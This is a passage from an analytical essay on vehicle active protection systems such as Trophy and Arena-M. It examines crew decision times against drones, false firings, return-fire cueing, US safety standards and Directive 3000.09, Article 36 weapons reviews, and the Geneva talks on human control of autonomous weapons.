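| 250 m (Drozd's range against rockets) | 7.7 s | 4.5 s |
| 50 m (where Arena starts to track rockets) | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 20 m (a drone coming over a nearby roof) | 0.03 s | None; too little for the machine alone |

With Elbit's detection distance, a commander could look at the drone through a camera, ask by radio whether it was friendly, and then approve the shot. Arena's detection distance would leave the commander about a second, barely enough to select a target already in view and far too little to work out whose it was. The West Point cadets in Kahn's experiment had at least seven seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly. The radar would have to detect the drone at about 230 metres to give a commander seven seconds, or 375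 metres if the drone flew at 50 metres per second.

The pilot can prevent that by flying low behind houses or trees, or by diving from a direction the sensors do not cover.

The commander also has less time to decide about each drone when several attack at once. Suppose they arrive one second apart, the radar detects each at 250 metres, and the commander spends seven seconds on each in turn. The commander approves the first shot with 0.7 seconds to spare, but the second drone hits the tank before the commander has finished judging it. With detection at 1,500 metres, the commander could deal with eight drones before falling behind. Ukrainian forces have reportedly needed 15 to 20 drones to destroy one protected tank.

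The commander could instead approve a whole group, for example by allowing the system to fire at everything coming from the north during the next minute. This is much faster, but it again authorises fire in advance, and it would also cover a friendly drone that arrived from the north during that minute.

Some drones drop grenades instead of ramming the tank. The War Zone expects that an active protection system would fire at the falling grenade. Ignoring air resistance, a grenade dropped from 100 metres takes 4.3 seconds to fall to within 10 metres of the tank, so a person would have about four seconds to decide if the radar detected the grenade as it left the drone. The person would have little to judge, because a grenade falling on a tank is plainly an attack.

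For single drones seen early, designers could have the system wait for the crew's approval or fire unless someone cancels the shot. If the crew are distracted, waiting for approval leaves the tank undefended, while firing by default may destroy a friendly drone. Either rule could apply only to slow objects, with the system still firing automatically at anything as fast as a rocket. Published descriptions of Trophy and Arena-M mention no such arrangement. Having a few seconds to cancel a shot would not guarantee a good decision. The Patriot operators who shot down the British Tornado had ten seconds to do so.

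### Birds, friendly drones and a lower speed limit

Active protection systems look for objects that fly much faster than a typical small drone. The War Zone says it may be relatively easy to change the sensor settings so that the systems recognise drones as well. It is harder to do this without also making them fire at harmless things such as birds. Birds were easy to exclude when the slowest threat flew at 100 metres per second, but many birds fly at 10 to 20 metres per second, and drones can too. If the software ignores everything below 25 metres per second, a pilot who knows this can avoid detection by flying more slowly.

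Small drones also return a weak radar echo. In 2025 Russian sources blamed this for Arena-M's difficulties with FPV drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Fails to Adapt Arena-M Active Protection System to Intercept FPV Drones*. The tank historian Andrii Tarasenko doubted this explanation, arguing that any drone that endangers a tank carries a warhead, and therefore metal that a radar should detect. He suspected the radar had more serious faults than the Russians admitted.

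A drone can also turn, which makes the computer's prediction of its path less reliable. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it can shift its path by 20 metres in two seconds. A rocket that could turn as sharply would shift by less than half a metre in the 0.3 seconds it takes to cover its last 90 metres. A drone two seconds away may therefore hit the tank even if it seems about to pass well clear, or turn away even if it is heading straight for the tank. The commander has most time to decide when the drone is 1.5 kilometres away, but at that distance its course is very weak evidence of where it is going.

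Friendly drones fly near tanks all the time, whereas friendly troops almost never fire an RPG towards one on purpose. A reconnaissance drone returning to soldiers beside a vehicle flies straight at the vehicle and slows down, much as an attacking drone might, so a rule based on speed and path cannot tell them apart. An army could fit its drones with radio identifiers, but a drone whose identifier failed would then look hostile. Civilians fly drones too. A Rafael representative told Calibre Defence that Trophy now has to deal with threats including simple drones that anyone can buy online.

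A commander with a camera and a radio may be able to distinguish these cases, so human judgement is more useful here than against a rocket. A drone's slowness makes it harder for the machine to classify but gives a person more time to do so. When drones are noticed late or arrive in large numbers, the person loses that time and the machine still has trouble classifying them.

### What the crew authorised

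A commander who arms a system built to stop rockets and missiles authorises it to fire at fast objects on a collision course. If engineers later lower the minimum target speed, a commander who flips the same switch also authorises it to fire at drones, and it might fire by mistake at large birds or a neighbouring platoon's quadcopter.

Such a change can be hard to notice from inside the vehicle. Rafael's representative told Calibre Defence that Trophy needed only "some software upgrades, and minor changes to the hardware" to intercept drones. Calibre Defence's *Operation Roaring Lion*, an article on Hezbollah's drone attacks, says it is unclear whether the whole Israeli force has received the upgrade. Two tanks in the same company might therefore respond differently to the same drone, and a commander who switched tanks would need to know about the difference.

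An old authorisation covers drones only if the commander who gives it knows that the system now fires at them. Telling the commander about the upgrade once may not be enough, because the commander's routine also has to change. The old settings put only people close to the tank at risk, but now the commander also has to find out who is flying drones nearby and warn them before arming the system. Whether lawyers must review the modified weapon again is a separate question.

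A separate control for drones would help more than a briefing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia upgrades T-90 tank to fight drones, but experts see weak spots* (2026), Russia gave Arena-M's software a special mode for intercepting drones in 2025. The Russian announcement does not make clear whether the commander can select this mode. If he can, he can leave it off while friendly drones are landing and stay protected against missiles. If the software runs it all the time, he has to either accept the wider range of targets or switch the whole system off.

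Russian crews seem to decide when to arm the system. Euromaidan Press' *Russia took the cages off its newest tanks* (2026) cites a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that the commander switches Arena-M on when reconnaissance or a drone detector warns of an attack. This is a narrower authorisation than arming Trophy for a whole journey, and it is practical because drones are slow enough that an early warning can leave time to switch the system on. But it makes the tank's protection depend on the detector. Many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, which a drone controlled through an optical fibre does not send.

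### Arena-M near Dobropillia

In late July 2026, Russian forces attacked towards Dobropillia, in Ukraine's Donetsk region. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* lists seven to nine tanks and two other armoured vehicles in the attack. Some of the tanks carried Arena-M instead of the welded cages that Russian crews had relied on against drones. The attack failed, and it is the best public evidence so far of how such a system performs against FPV drones.

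Some of that evidence is video from Ukrainian drones. In an analysis for Janes, *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV*, Vranic and Barton concluded that a Russian tank, number 133, probably shot down a quadcopter with its Arena-M system. The blast went upwards, which fits a launch from the tank better than a drone's impact, and burning debris lay behind the tank as it drove on. Other drones later destroyed the tank. A second tank with Arena-M also appears to have been destroyed, and the fate of a third is unclear.

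Other observers of footage from the assault disagreed about whether the system had reacted. Euromaidan Press reports that one Russian armour specialist saw no reaction, with the system's munitions still in their launchers. Another observer, Matt Drew, pointed to a puff of smoke from the turret and to several drone feeds that cut out before they reached the tank. If the specialist was right about the tank he was watching, he could not determine from the video alone whether the radar had failed or the commander had not switched the system on.

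The report that tank 133's system stopped seven drones comes from Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone specialist who had spoken to the unit involved. "Unfortunately, it works," he wrote, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukraine's Security Service released video of the same tank with its interceptor cells empty. Putiata has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well a Russian system works, so his account deserves more weight than Russian advertising, but it is second-hand and covers one tank. Arena-M carries 12 interceptors. If all 12 were loaded, the system fired five more than the number of drones it stopped, so some probably missed, or it fired more than once at the same drone, or it fired at something harmless.

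According to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Aug. 7-10, 2026* (2026), Putiata also said that destroying one of these tanks took 15 to 20 drones on average. The Institute for the Study of War writes that Arena-M increased the number needed by 15 to 20. The figure is more likely to be the total, because Euromaidan Press, which quotes Putiata directly, also reports it that way. On either reading, the system forced Ukraine to use more drones but did not save the tanks.

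Improvised armour can absorb even more. The Conflict Intelligence Team, which analyses the war from open sources, notes that "turtle tanks", covered in welded metal sheds, reportedly took several dozen drones to destroy. But a turtle tank can hardly fight, while a tank with Arena-M can still turn its turret and fire. Arena-M's main limitation, apart from the number of rounds, is that infantry cannot ride on top of the tank, which is awkward in assaults meant largely to carry infantry forward.

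Drones also increase the danger to soldiers on foot, because the system may fire many times in one attack. If each interception carried the 5 per cent risk assumed earlier for a soldier near the vehicle, seven interceptions would give that soldier about a 30 per cent chance of death or serious injury. A commander who had reasonably accepted the risk of a single shot at a missile might not accept the higher risk.

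Russian official accounts are more positive but add little. *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, acknowledged in August that there was no summary data yet on the Arena-M system's use in battle. Two months later, the newspaper's *Танковая "Арена" в новой версии будет очередями бить по роям вражеских дронов* (2026) described T-90M tanks shooting down large numbers of drones while firing their guns on the move, but this was during an exercise, where the organisers choose when the drones come and from where. The same article calls Russia the only country whose heavy armour carries combat-tested systems, but contradicts this by describing Israeli tanks intercepting missiles in Lebanon.

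Tarasenko told Militarnyi that Russia plans to triple the number of interceptors on Arena-M to 36 by early 2027 (*Russia Working to Increase Number of Interceptor Munitions in Arena-M Active Protection*). He doubts that this is possible with the present munition. More launchers would make the turret too wide, and the connection between turret and hull cannot carry the data that launchers on the hull would need. The present munition is also more powerful than it needs to be to stop a drone, because engineers designed it in the 1990s mainly to stop missiles. A smaller one made for drones would take up less room and would not need to react as quickly.

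A smaller charge might also be less dangerous to soldiers nearby, though nobody has published a test of one. With 36 rounds, the system could fire for much longer under one authorisation, so the commander would have more reason to check between attacks whether it should stay armed.

### Trophy, the K2 and a homemade cage

Trophy originally could not engage targets directly above its vehicle, according to an early 2024 article in The War Zone on using these systems against drones. This mattered less when the threats came from men on the ground with rocket launchers. Hamas exposed this weakness on 7 October 2023, when it attacked Merkava tanks with drones.

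Rafael says it has closed the gap, and told Calibre Defence about a live-fire test in which Trophy, mounted on a test rig, intercepted a large jet-powered drone in a near-vertical dive. The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* describes a similar interception in one of the company's promotional videos. These tests suggest the new version can fire upwards. They are much weaker evidence that it can intercept small quadcopters, because a large jet-powered drone is easier for radar to detect and to distinguish from a bird.

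The fighting in Lebanon in 2026 has been less favourable. The Washington Examiner's *Hezbollah scores first confirmed Merkava tank kill with an FPV drone* reports that a Hezbollah drone destroyed a Merkava in the spring, the first confirmed case of its kind. Its pilot probably controlled it through an optical fibre, which makes radio jamming useless. SOFX's *Hezbollah FPV Drones Hit Trophy-Equipped Namer IFV Variant in Southern Lebanon* describes footage from April of drones hitting a heavy troop carrier fitted with Trophy, though the outlet could not verify it. Российская газета claims that Trophy failed to detect steeply diving drones in Lebanon and that Israel has so far only tested a fix. The newspaper was promoting a rival system, but the reported hits are consistent with its claim.

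The strikes Hezbollah has published do not show that the upgraded Trophy fails. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows whether those vehicles had the upgrade, whether their crews had armed it, or whether any rounds were left. Hezbollah also chooses which strikes to publish, and it has little reason to show drones that Trophy destroyed. By August, Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures, but drones still threatened its troops (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*). The War Zone's *Israel Now Using Netting To Protect Combat Vehicles* describes netting, one of the simpler countermeasures.

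In November 2026, German soldiers of the 45th Panzer Brigade in Lithuania similarly fitted a steel mesh cage above the turret of a Leopard 2A7A1 that already carried Trophy. They cut the mesh with grinders and bolted it on panel by panel, according to Militarnyi's *Improvised Cage Armor Installed on a German Leopard 2 Tank* (2026). The cage is meant to stop drones before they reach the thin roof, or to make their warheads less effective. The soldiers evidently did not want to rely on Trophy alone. A cage also has an advantage for human control, because it cannot fire at a friendly drone by mistake.

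South Korea's planned upgrade of the K2 is years from service, so there is no record of how it performs. Militarnyi explains that its jammer will block the radio signals that control drones and roadside bombs, but jamming would not affect a drone controlled through an optical fibre. The upgrade's remotely controlled gun could matter more for human control. A crew member can fire it from inside the hull, and The War Zone suggests that a protection system's radar could direct such a gun at drones. If the radar detected a single drone early enough, a gunner could check the picture and decide whether to shoot, leaving automatic interception for any that got closer.

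### Firing back at the shooter

A system that has traced a rocket back to its shooter can also help the crew attack that person. In Warrior Maven's *The Army has purchased an emerging technology for Abrams tanks*, an official of DRS, the American company that sells Trophy with Rafael, said that while Trophy deals with the rocket, the main gun, a sensor or a smaller weapon can turn towards the firing point. The industry calls this "slew-to-cue". Lieutenant General John Murray of the US Army told the same outlet that the Army was finding it could build the function into the Abrams.

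The official said that with Trophy "I am no longer on the defensive", which is a fair description of the change. The interceptor strikes a munition and injures people only by accident. Return fire is aimed at a person, who may be in a building with other people, and a tank shell can kill everyone in the room.

The crew usually have time to decide whether to return fire. They have until the attacker's next shot, and the armed system still protects the tank while they look. Waiting may let the attacker escape or call in a second team, so commanders will feel pressure to shoot quickly. But they can take a few seconds to look through the sight, or ask the infantry what is in the house. In the DRS official's account, the machine points and the crew then engage, identify the target or call in fire from elsewhere. No source describes a system that fires back without a human decision.

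The machine's cue can still influence that decision. A gunner who had to find the shooter would scan the whole street. With slew-to-cue, the gunner sees one magnified window, already in the sights, seconds after an explosion. A person at that window may be the attacker, or a resident who has come to see what the noise was. Automation bias makes the gunner more likely to assume it is the attacker, and the other windows, where the real attacker might be, are outside the magnified view.

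The estimated firing point may also be wrong. An error of one degree in the measured course moves it by about 5 metres for a shooter 300 metres away, enough to point the gun at the neighbouring flat. At one kilometre the error is 17 metres. A guided missile may have turned during its flight, so the last few hundred metres of its path may not lead back to the launcher. The track itself may also be false. If the tank whose Trophy fired by mistake in 2013 had also swung its main gun towards the supposed attacker, it would have aimed at a place where there was no attacker.

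The cue is nearly useless for finding a drone's pilot, who may be kilometres away and can choose any route to the tank. The Conflict Intelligence Team reports that Russian forces near Dobropillia increasingly fly drones with 50 kilometres of optical fibre. Tracing back the last few seconds of such a drone's flight might turn the gun towards a gap between two houses that the drone had flown through. If the display marked that gap in the same way as a rocket's firing point, it could lead the crew to shoot at the people living there.

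Designers can reduce these risks without giving up the warning. The system could turn a camera first and leave the gunner to move the gun. The display could show the origin as an area as wide as the likely error, and show no origin for a drone. The army could require the gunner to name what he or she sees there, such as a launcher or an armed man, before the commander gives permission to fire. This takes a few seconds, which the crew did not have while the rocket was in the air.

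## Rules and reviews that apply before the system is used

Nobody can check an interception while it happens, so the checks have to be made beforehand. Engineers analyse how the software could hurt someone, testers fire at the system, lawyers decide whether an army may use it, officials approve it for service, and commanders set rules for arming it. If they all miss a fault, the crew will learn of it only when the system fires at the wrong thing or fails to fire at a rocket.

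### Design safety

American weapons engineers work to MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety. They list the ways a system could injure people and rate each hazard by how severe and how probable it is. Probability is hard to estimate for software, which fails whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs rather than by wearing out. Engineers therefore rate software by how much control it has over the hazard, using the standard's five categories. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official classifications.

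| Software control category | What the software does | Example on an armoured vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene before an accident | Firing an interceptor on the computer's decision alone |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or shows a warning on which the operator must act at once | Firing only if a separate safety device has time to block a faulty command |
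| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent back-ups | Turning the main gun towards a shooter, while the gunner decides whether to fire |
| 4. Influential | Gives the operator safety-related information but requires no action to prevent an accident | Showing how many rounds are left |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and gives no safety-related information | Logging fuel use |

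The software that fires an active protection system (APS) plausibly belongs in category 1. The crew's off switch does not move it to category 2, because nobody could use the switch in the time between a computer error and the shot. A manufacturer might argue for category 2 if an independent device could block a faulty command in time. The manufacturer of ADS, the German system that uses both radar and optical sensors, might be able to make that argument.

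The argument would not help the manufacturer much. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst likely accident, and because an interceptor can kill, that severity is the highest on the scale. Software in either category then needs the most thorough checking, in which engineers analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. For category 3 they could omit the code analysis. If they skip required work on the most critical software, the remaining risk counts as high under the standard, and a senior acquisition official must accept it before anyone uses the system.

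Reading the code can reveal faults that live firing would probably miss. For example, a commander might rearm a zone while the radar is holding a false track there. To test this, testers would have to create the false track and rearm the zone at the right moment, but an analyst could look up what the program does with old tracks.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a hazard. Engineers should first try to eliminate it through design, then make the design less dangerous, then add safety devices, then warnings, and finally rely on procedures and training. For an APS, an interceptor that directs its blast at the ground makes the design less dangerous. A switch on the rear ramp that cuts power to the rear launcher would be a safety device, and a siren outside the vehicle would be a warning. Telling infantry to stay 30 metres away is a procedure, the weakest kind of protection. Soldiers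 under fire often shelter behind the tank despite such instructions.

### Testing

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select or engage targets with some autonomy. It requires designers to follow the safety standard MIL-STD-882E and requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Early American trials of anti-missile defences on armoured vehicles included no countermeasures and very little clutter, so they would not have met the testing requirement.

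The directive defines failure broadly, including failures caused by decoys, jamming, coding errors and operator mistakes. An APS that fires at a decoy rocket exactly as its programmers intended may therefore still have failed. The Pentagon asks for an "acceptable" level of false firings that still lets the weapon do its job, rather than the fewest possible, which a system could achieve by never firing. It gives no number, so somebody in the programme has to choose one and set the firing threshold to match.

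Testing continues after the first version enters service. When engineers change the software, testers must check that its safety features still work. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, can order further tests for each new operating state. If engineers change how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need a new operational test. The standby zones that sergeants requested for the Bradley could add new states and new transitions, including the risky one from standby to armed.

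Tests protect people best when the results come before the decision to buy. The Defense Department announced in February 2018 that Trophy would go on Abrams tanks, but the more demanding tests ended only in September 2019. By then a bad result could still have led to repairs or restrictions, but stopping the purchase would have been much harder.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Germany, Norway and the other European buyers of the Leopard 2A8 have joined the Protocol. Israel and the United States have not, but US Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the American military acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

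Because the duty also covers acquisition, Norway cannot leave the review of Trophy to Israel or to the manufacturer. But its lawyers may struggle to get the facts they need about the system, as the US Army did when it tested Trophy. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough it was.

A reviewer of an APS would need to ask at least these questions:

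- What does it fire at? A missile in flight is a lawful target, but the reviewer also needs the rate at which the system fires at other things.
- How far do the fragments fly, and how likely are they to injure someone at each distance?
- Can the crew limit the effects, for example by putting one side in standby?
- Does the interceptor injure people in a way that the law forbids? Another treaty bans weapons designed to wound with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.
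- In which places or circumstances should the army forbid crews to arm it?

Rafael's risk figure for Trophy does not include a distance, so a reviewer who accepted it still could not answer the second question or tell a commander whether civilians on the opposite pavement were in danger.

The law also requires a commander to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and to take precautions. These duties apply to defensive weapons too, because the Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence against an enemy in defence. With an APS, the commander has to weigh harm against advantage when deciding whether to arm it. The reviewer cannot make that judgement for every street in advance, but can insist that the commander receives the figures needed to make it.

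Lawyers also have to decide when an upgrade needs a new review. In the United States it does, because the directive covers modifications. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, so states have to judge whether a change is large enough to count. Lowering the minimum target speed so that an APS fires at drones is a strong candidate for review, even if it changes only a few lines of code. The system would then fire at a class of objects that includes friendly and civilian aircraft, which the first reviewer had no reason to consider.

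Links between vehicles make it harder to define what the weapon includes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari discusses a definition that diplomats agreed in September and warns that sensors merely capable of supplying data to an autonomous weapon might count as parts of it and need review. This would be sensible for an APS in some cases. If one tank's radar can trigger another tank to fire, a lawyer who examined each tank separately would miss errors that arise between them.

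### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's central rule on human control requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require anyone to approve each shot. It does not define "appropriate", so the level can differ between a sentry gun and a system that shoots at rockets.

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Three officials must approve it again before it enters service, one of them different from the first round. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

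The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. The exemption that fits an APS covers a weapon which meets all of these conditions:

- It is operator-supervised.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It defends a platform with people aboard, or an installation with personnel.

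A similar exemption covers vehicles without a crew. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They still need safety engineering, tests, a legal review, trained operators, and controls that show the system's status and let the crew turn its functions on and off. Officials must also document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding.

Some changes to an APS would take it outside the exemption. The table applies the directive's rules to several possible changes, assuming that the system counts as operator-supervised.

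| Use or change | Is a senior review necessary? |
|---|---|
| Intercepting rockets aimed at a crewed tank | No |
| Software upgrade to intercept drones as well | Probably not, since drones are materiel |
| The same system on a vehicle with no crew | No, under the separate exemption |
| Main gun turns to the firing point and the gunner decides whether to shoot | No, because a person selects the target |
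| Main gun fires back at the shooter automatically | Yes, because the target is a person |

A modified version of a weapon that has passed a senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. An upgrade that lets an APS fire at drones would fit this description well. But an APS that was exempt from the start never needed that approval, and a modified version is still exempt as long as its intended use meets the conditions. The drone upgrade, the largest change yet in what these systems fire at, could therefore reach American tanks without a senior review, though testers and lawyers would still have to examine it.

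The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds, and the condition could exclude some defence against drones. When a radar detects a single drone far away, someone probably has time to decide. A drone that appears over a nearby roof clearly meets the condition, and a swarm qualifies as a saturation attack.

### Whether the crew supervises the shot

The exemption depends on the term "operator-supervised", which the directive describes in two ways. One passage mentions operators who can "override operation of the weapon system", which the crew of an armoured vehicle can do with the off switch. The glossary entry is stricter and requires "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", an ability no vehicle crew has during an interception. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, likewise describes operators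 who can monitor and halt a weapon's engagement.

The drafters wrote the senior-review exemption for time-critical attacks, so they can hardly have meant that supervision requires being able to stop each shot. Under that reading, an APS would not count as operator-supervised and would need the review. The exemption would also be nearly useless, because the faster an attack is, the less chance anyone has to stop the response. It would cover a defence against slow drones but not one against RPGs.

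They more plausibly meant that operators should be able to stop a weapon that has begun to go wrong before it does too much damage. This is a useful safeguard on a base-defence gun that fires for several seconds, but it offers little protection against the first false firing of an APS, which may kill the soldier standing beside the launcher.

The term "operator-supervised" is therefore misleading when applied to a single interception, although it accurately describes a patrol. The Pentagon could avoid this confusion by stating, in the document that records why a system is exempt, what the crew can stop, how quickly, and how much damage one mistaken shot could do before they intervene. If that damage could include several deaths, an exemption based on supervision is hard to defend, and the senior officials should review the system even though it is defensive.

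### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No new text seems to have appeared by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the one to use. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed that version as the latest in March, before the order.

The president's memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for adapting commercial or open-source AI. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He doubted that anyone could analyse the risks properly in 90 days. He feared that weaker reviews would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies would then restrict American bases and flights. An enemy might also deliberately cause such an incident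 by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too hastily.

Gallego's letter does not mention vehicle defences, but the last danger applies to them. A person with a cheap decoy rocket could try to make a tank's armed defence system fire into a street in an allied country. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in host countries, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

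A shorter senior review would change little for an active protection system (APS), because an APS can already be exempt from it. Weaker testing would do much more harm. A crew that cannot correct a false firing depends on testers to find out how often false firings happen and which birds, bullets or friendly drones trigger them.

A revision could also make the directive clearer. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The entry for operator-supervised weapons would be a good place to start, since one added sentence could settle whether the operator must be able to stop the current engagement or only the next one.

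Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November on a memo that is also meant to speed up the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. If the memo covers vehicle defences with a drone upgrade, there will be pressure to shorten tests just when the systems start firing at slower and more ambiguous objects.

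### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when soldiers may use force. They usually let a soldier fire at an attacker. An active protection system (APS) cannot apply such a rule, so the rules have to govern the decision to arm it.

Useful rules would specify who may arm the system and where, which sectors go into standby when infantry get out, who tells the crew about friendly drones, and what the crew should do after an unexplained firing. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators have the training to do so. Armies publish very little about their rules for active protection systems.

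The rules for when to arm the system should depend on where it is used. Israeli crews normally leave Trophy armed for a whole operation, which makes sense in Gaza, where an attack could come at any moment. A German crew on exercise in Lithuania faces almost no chance of an RPG attack but drives past villages and other vehicles. Following the Israeli rule there would put local people at risk for almost no gain in protection, so the crew would do better to keep the system in standby until intelligence warned of an attack.

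Rules can also be too strict. A headquarters might react to a false firing as the US Air Force reacted to Patriot's errors, and require crews to get its permission before arming the system. A tank that drove into an ambush would then have no defence against the first rocket. The commander on the spot needs authority to arm the system at once, as well as clear limits on where to use it.

### The talks in Geneva

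Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision that most others support.

On 4 September 2026 the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on elements for a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats the following week that the elements cover human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form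 of human control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but said it did not reflect all the progress made.

Support for going further was broad. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October. A group of seven states wanted a draft protocol in 2027, and the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee proposed 2028.

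The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty, regretted the outcome.

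The new instrument might not cover APS. A draft from December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would plainly have covered them, because a weapon could count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if it was used only to destroy objects, and even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. The September definition instead covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". An APS aims at a rocket, but its fragments can kill a bystander, so whether the definition covers it depends on whether any resulting death counts or only the target's.

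States had argued over the word "lethal" before. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that Israel, South Korea and the United States supported restrictive readings, while Singapore wanted to cover only weapons designed to kill. Norway replied that this would limit the subject to anti-personnel weapons, although the law of war protects more than people. Israel, South Korea and the United States make or use APS and would benefit if a narrow reading exempted these systems. Norway opposed such a reading even though it has bought Trophy, an APS.

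### Whether to exempt defensive systems

Any exemption for defensive weapons would cover a large group. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), calls them the most common weapons with autonomous functions and includes anti-personnel mines among its examples. A state that wants to exempt APS therefore needs a narrower description than "defensive".

The best reason for an exemption is that these systems fire at weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes things that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks, from things that become targets through their use. A missile remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. The ICRC therefore wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by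 nature, and to ban those that people's presence can trigger. An APS that stops only rockets and missiles would comply with both rules. Earlier drafts contained the limit on targets, but negotiators had removed it by August.

Automatic anti-missile defences on armoured vehicles have a short reach. The ICRC (2026) objects that users of autonomous weapons cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The crew of a vehicle with such a defence do not know when it will fire, but they know its target will be close to the vehicle and, if the system works properly, flying towards them. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot would in effect forbid defence against an RPG fired from across the street, so states whose soldiers face RPGs would refuse to join.

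One argument against a full exemption is that fragments endanger bystanders whatever the system was aiming at. A full exemption would also remove the duties to test the system and limit its use, which matter most for a weapon that nobody can stop in time. In addition, a tank uses its active protection system when it attacks as well as when it defends.

Drones further weaken the case for exempting active protection systems (APS). An attack drone may differ from a hobbyist's only in carrying an explosive, and radar may be unable to tell them apart. The ICRC's limit suits a Kornet missile but is hard to apply to a quadcopter, because the same model can be used as a weapon or for filming. A state that exempted APS in 2017 would have exempted a defence against rockets, but a later software upgrade could have enabled it to shoot down a journalist's drone.

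A limited exemption would be better than a full one. Negotiators could exempt active protection systems (APS) from any rule that a person must approve each shot, while keeping the duties to test, review and restrict them. They could limit the exemption to systems that fire only at munitions on course to hit the vehicle or pass very close to it, within a stated distance. An upgrade that lets a system fire at drones would then fall outside the exemption until the state had shown how the system distinguishes an attacking drone from a harmless one, or how the crew will make that decision when time allows.

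## Whether arming the system in advance counts as human control

Because the crew cannot approve or cancel individual shots by an APS, any human control over it must come from the earlier decision to arm the system. Diplomats and scholars discuss whether this is enough as a question of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, as Bode and Watts recount in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). The phrase has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that people must have enough knowledge of a weapon, and enough time and power to control it, to answer for its use.

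### The case for control in advance

Someone who thinks that arming is enough can argue as follows:

1. The commander chooses when and where to arm the system.
2. The system fires only at munitions.
3. It reaches only a short distance, and each engagement lasts less than a second.
4. It behaves predictably.
5. Therefore whatever it does while armed is the result of the commander's choice.

On this argument, arming the system in advance counts as human control even if nobody supervises the shot. An artillery officer cannot recall a shell, but still controls it by choosing to fire it at a known place with a known effect. Arming the system is supposed to be the same kind of act, with a delay between the decision and the shot, but the comparison is weaker because people move about during that delay.

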